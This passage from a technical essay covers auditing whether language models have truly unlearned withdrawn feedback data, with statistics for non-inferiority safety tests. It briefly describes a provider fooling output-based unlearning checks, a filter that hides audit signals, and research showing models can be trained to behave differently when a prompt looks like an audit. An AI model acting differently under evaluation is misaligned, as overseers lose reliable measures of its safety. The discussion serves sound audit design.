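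A low bound is weaker evidence than a high one. Gradient ascent scored only 0.17 on a small model of Shakespeare's text, and one certified method scored about zero even when its settings allowed an $\varepsilon$ of 100,000, so the audit can miss a lot. The audit also took 60 rounds of training and unlearning for each uncertified setting, which was practical for the study's small networks but would take a great deal of computation for a language model with billions of weights.

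Some audits have to allow for a dishonest provider. Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, showed with image classifiers that a provider could pass output-based checks about 97% of the time without changing how the model represents the data internally. Their check compares the internal activations of the original and submitted models, and uses retained examples to separate changes specific to the forgotten data from general drift. It was correct 95% to 99% of the time. That accuracy may not hold for a language model's preferences, which may change little under honest retraining.

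Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, instead add evidence of deletion by training the unlearned model further. Their audit uses the average drop in log-probability per token,

$$G(x,y)=\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t\big[\log p_{\text{original}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\log p_{\text{unlearned}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\big].$$

The extra training, called GapWiden, pushes $G$ above 6 for forgotten answers and keeps it near zero for retained ones. The provider can then show a clear difference between the two groups.

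That difference isn't evidence that the model resembles a retrained one. With $G=6$, each token of a forgotten answer is on average about 400 times less likely than before. If the answer was an ordinary refusal, retraining might have left its probability nearly unchanged, so a properly retrained model could fail the audit and a badly damaged one could pass. GapWiden also makes forgotten records easier for outsiders to detect. For two unlearning methods, it raised an attacker's advantage over chance from about 0.1 to between 0.26 and 0.30.

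Tiwary and colleagues add a filter called GapVeil to hide the signal from users. The original model drafts each answer, and the system rejects drafts that the audit would flag. The original weights therefore stay in use, along with whatever they learned from the withdrawn data. On one benchmark of news articles, the combined system also lowered the score on retained material from 0.57 to 0.38. The researchers did not include safety in their four measures, so a developer who adds an audit signal would have to repeat the safety tests on the complete system.

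### A test for retained alignment

A safety evaluation should give the same prompts to the original, retrained and unlearned models. The invented results below show why it needs all three.

| Test | Original | Retrained | Unlearned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers to fraud requests in English | 2% | 2% | 6% |
| Harmful answers to medical requests in Swahili | 3% | 9% | 9% |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 8% | 8% | 15% |
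| Giving in to a mistaken user | 12% | 10% | 10% |

The rises in harmful answers about fraud and in over-refusal are method effects, because retraining left both rates unchanged. The rise in Swahili is a data effect, so a better method would not prevent it. The small improvement in the last row is an expected result of the withdrawal.

The developer should choose the test categories before seeing any results and include those where the contributor supplied much of the data. Attribution scores can help identify others. The tests for each category of harm should include harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones, in each language the developer supports. Honesty tests should measure several behaviours, including whether the model admits ignorance truthfully and whether it abandons correct answers under pressure. Some test conversations should continue after the first refusal, since the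 model may comply after a follow-up question.

Fixed benchmarks can miss damage in areas they don't cover. Ko, Just and Fleming (2025), in *Probing Hidden Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, searched for questions that the original models could answer and the unlearned ones could not. In the worst case, 98.7% of their test questions produced irrelevant or nonsensical answers. Because they were looking for failures, this figure does not estimate how often the models would fail in ordinary use. A developer could run the same kind of search for requests that the original model refused and the unlearned one no longer does.

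### How many prompts a safety claim needs

Finding no significant difference between two models in a small test is weak evidence that they are equally safe. Suppose a retrained model gives harmful answers to 2 of 100 prompts and an unlearned model to 5 of 100. The difference is not statistically significant, but the data are also consistent with the unlearned model being 7 points worse.

A non-inferiority test asks whether the evidence rules out a loss larger than some margin. The developer chooses the margin in advance, based on how much additional harm would be acceptable. Let $p_r$ and $p_u$ be the retrained and unlearned models' true rates of harmful answers, and $\delta$ the margin. The number of independent prompts needed for each model is approximately

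$$n=\frac{(z_{1-\alpha}+z_{1-\beta})^2\,\big[p_r(1-p_r)+p_u(1-p_u)\big]}{\big(\delta-(p_u-p_r)\big)^2}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the chance of approving a model that is worse by exactly the margin, and $1-\beta$ is the test's power, the chance of approving a model that is good enough. (This $\beta$ has nothing to do with the one in RLHF.) With both rates at 2%, a margin of 1 percentage point, a one-sided error of 5% and 80% power,

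$$n=\frac{(1.645+0.842)^2\times 2\times 0.02\times 0.98}{0.01^2}\approx 2{,}400.$$

The unlearned model passes if the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval for its harmful-answer rate minus the retrained model's is below 1 percentage point. If the retrained model gives 48 harmful answers to 2,400 prompts and the unlearned model gives 54, the upper limit is about 0.9 points, so the unlearned model passes. If it gives 60, the limit is about 1.2 points and it fails, even though the measured difference is half a point. If the unlearned model's true rate were 2.5%, the developer would need about 10,900 prompts per model for the same power.

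These numbers are for one category. With only 240 prompts in a category, the test can support a margin no tighter than about 3.2 points, which would allow the rate of harmful answers to more than double. Requiring a model to pass in every category also makes a good model more likely to fail by chance. With ten independent categories and 80% power in each, a model exactly as safe as the retrained one has an 11% chance of passing them all. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 5,200 prompts per category.

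The prompts also have to be independent. Translating 300 requests into eight languages produces 2,400 prompts but only 300 situations, and a model that mishandles a request in one language is likely to mishandle it in others. If results for translations of the same request have a correlation of 0.3, the 2,400 prompts provide about as much information as 770 independent ones. Testing both models on the same prompts can reduce the number needed. If half of each model's harmful answers occur on the same prompts, an analysis that compares the models prompt by prompt needs only about 1,200 prompts.

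Adding prompts cannot remove the variation between training runs. Suppose the rate of harmful answers varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and the developer divides 2,400 prompts among three retrained models and another 2,400 among three unlearned ones. The variation between runs then adds about as much uncertainty as the sampling of prompts, and power falls from 80% to about 54%. Estimating that variation from only three runs adds further uncertainty. A developer who plans to release one of these models should also test that model thoroughly, because its rate of harmful answers may differ from the average across runs.

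If a model grades the answers, its mistakes affect the margin. A judge that catches 80% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 1% of safe ones turns a real difference of 1 point into a measured difference of 0.79. People should therefore check a sample from every model and language, including answers the judge passed.

Non-inferiority is the right standard for safety but not for removal. An unlearned model that gives far fewer harmful answers than the retrained one easily passes a non-inferiority test, though the withdrawn feedback may still be influencing it. To show that the unlearned model behaves like the retrained one, the developer has to rule out large differences in both directions.

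Two small losses can also add up to a large one. A retrained model might be 0.9 points worse than the original, and the unlearned model 0.9 points worse than the retrained one. Each difference is within a 1-point margin, but the unlearned model is 1.8 points worse than the original. The decision to release it should also depend on a direct comparison with the original and on a fixed limit for harmful answers.

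### Who needs which checkpoints

What a tester can establish depends on which models they can run:

| Access | Evidence about influence | Evidence about alignment |
|---|---|---|
| The released model only | Whether prompts can draw out the withdrawn material | Current behaviour |
| The original and unlearned models | How the loss changed on withdrawn and retained records | The total change since the withdrawal |
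| The original, unlearned and retrained models | How closely the unlearned model matches retraining | How much of the change the data and the method each caused |

A contributor can normally query only the released model, and the interface may not show the probabilities that most membership tests need. An outside auditor would need the original, unlearned and retrained policies, the reward models, the model as it was before preference training, the withdrawn records, and a matched comparison group. The auditor could run the tests on the developer's computers without taking copies, but would still need some assurance that the tested model is the one users receive.

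The original model learned from the withdrawn feedback, so a developer that keeps it for an audit should restrict access to it and set a date for deleting it.

Anyone who holds both the original and the updated model may also be able to find out who withdrew. When Gulati and Wunder compared each record's loss before and after exact retraining, they could separate deleted records from retained ones with an AUC above 0.99. Such a test would still produce many false positives when withdrawals are rare. If 1 record in 101 is deleted, and a test catches 97% of deleted records and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, only 49% of the flagged records are deleted. Gulati and Wunder projected that this share would be between 37% and 79% for their two best tests.

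Test results can also mislead if a model recognises that it is being tested. *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack* (Lip, 2026) shows that training can make a model behave differently when a prompt contains signs of an audit. Auditors can reduce the risk by writing new prompts that resemble ordinary use and keeping them out of any data used to repair the model. Comparing the three models helps only partly. If testing lowers the rate of harmful answers by the same amount in all three, the differences between them remain accurate, but the measured rates are too low.

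### When retraining is too expensive

Gulati and Wunder propose retraining only for a representative set of deletions to check that the audit works, then using the audit on deletion methods that need less computation, so a developer does not have to retrain for every request. For feedback, that set should include large contributors and people who supplied most of the data in one language or category of harm, because an audit tested only on random deletions may fail on these cases.

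The developer can also save computation by retraining from the last checkpoint that the feedback had not influenced. Retraining the reward model takes much less computation than retraining the policy, and can at least show whether the withdrawal changes which answers receive high scores. Retraining a smaller model of the same family may show which categories are at risk, but the size of the change may differ in the larger model.

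If retraining is impossible, the developer can still compare the unlearned model's safety with the original's. This comparison can justify a claim that harmful answers have not risen by more than the margin. But a model that had forgotten nothing would get the same result, so the developer cannot tell from it whether the withdrawn feedback still supports the model's refusals.

Tests for influence are more useful for finding failed unlearning than for proving that unlearning succeeded. If the unlearned model can still reproduce long passages from a withdrawn demonstration that appears nowhere else, some of the demonstration's influence probably remains. If the model cannot, or if a membership test scores near chance, the developer can report only that those tests found no influence. A stronger claim would need a method with a proven guarantee whose assumptions hold for the model in use.
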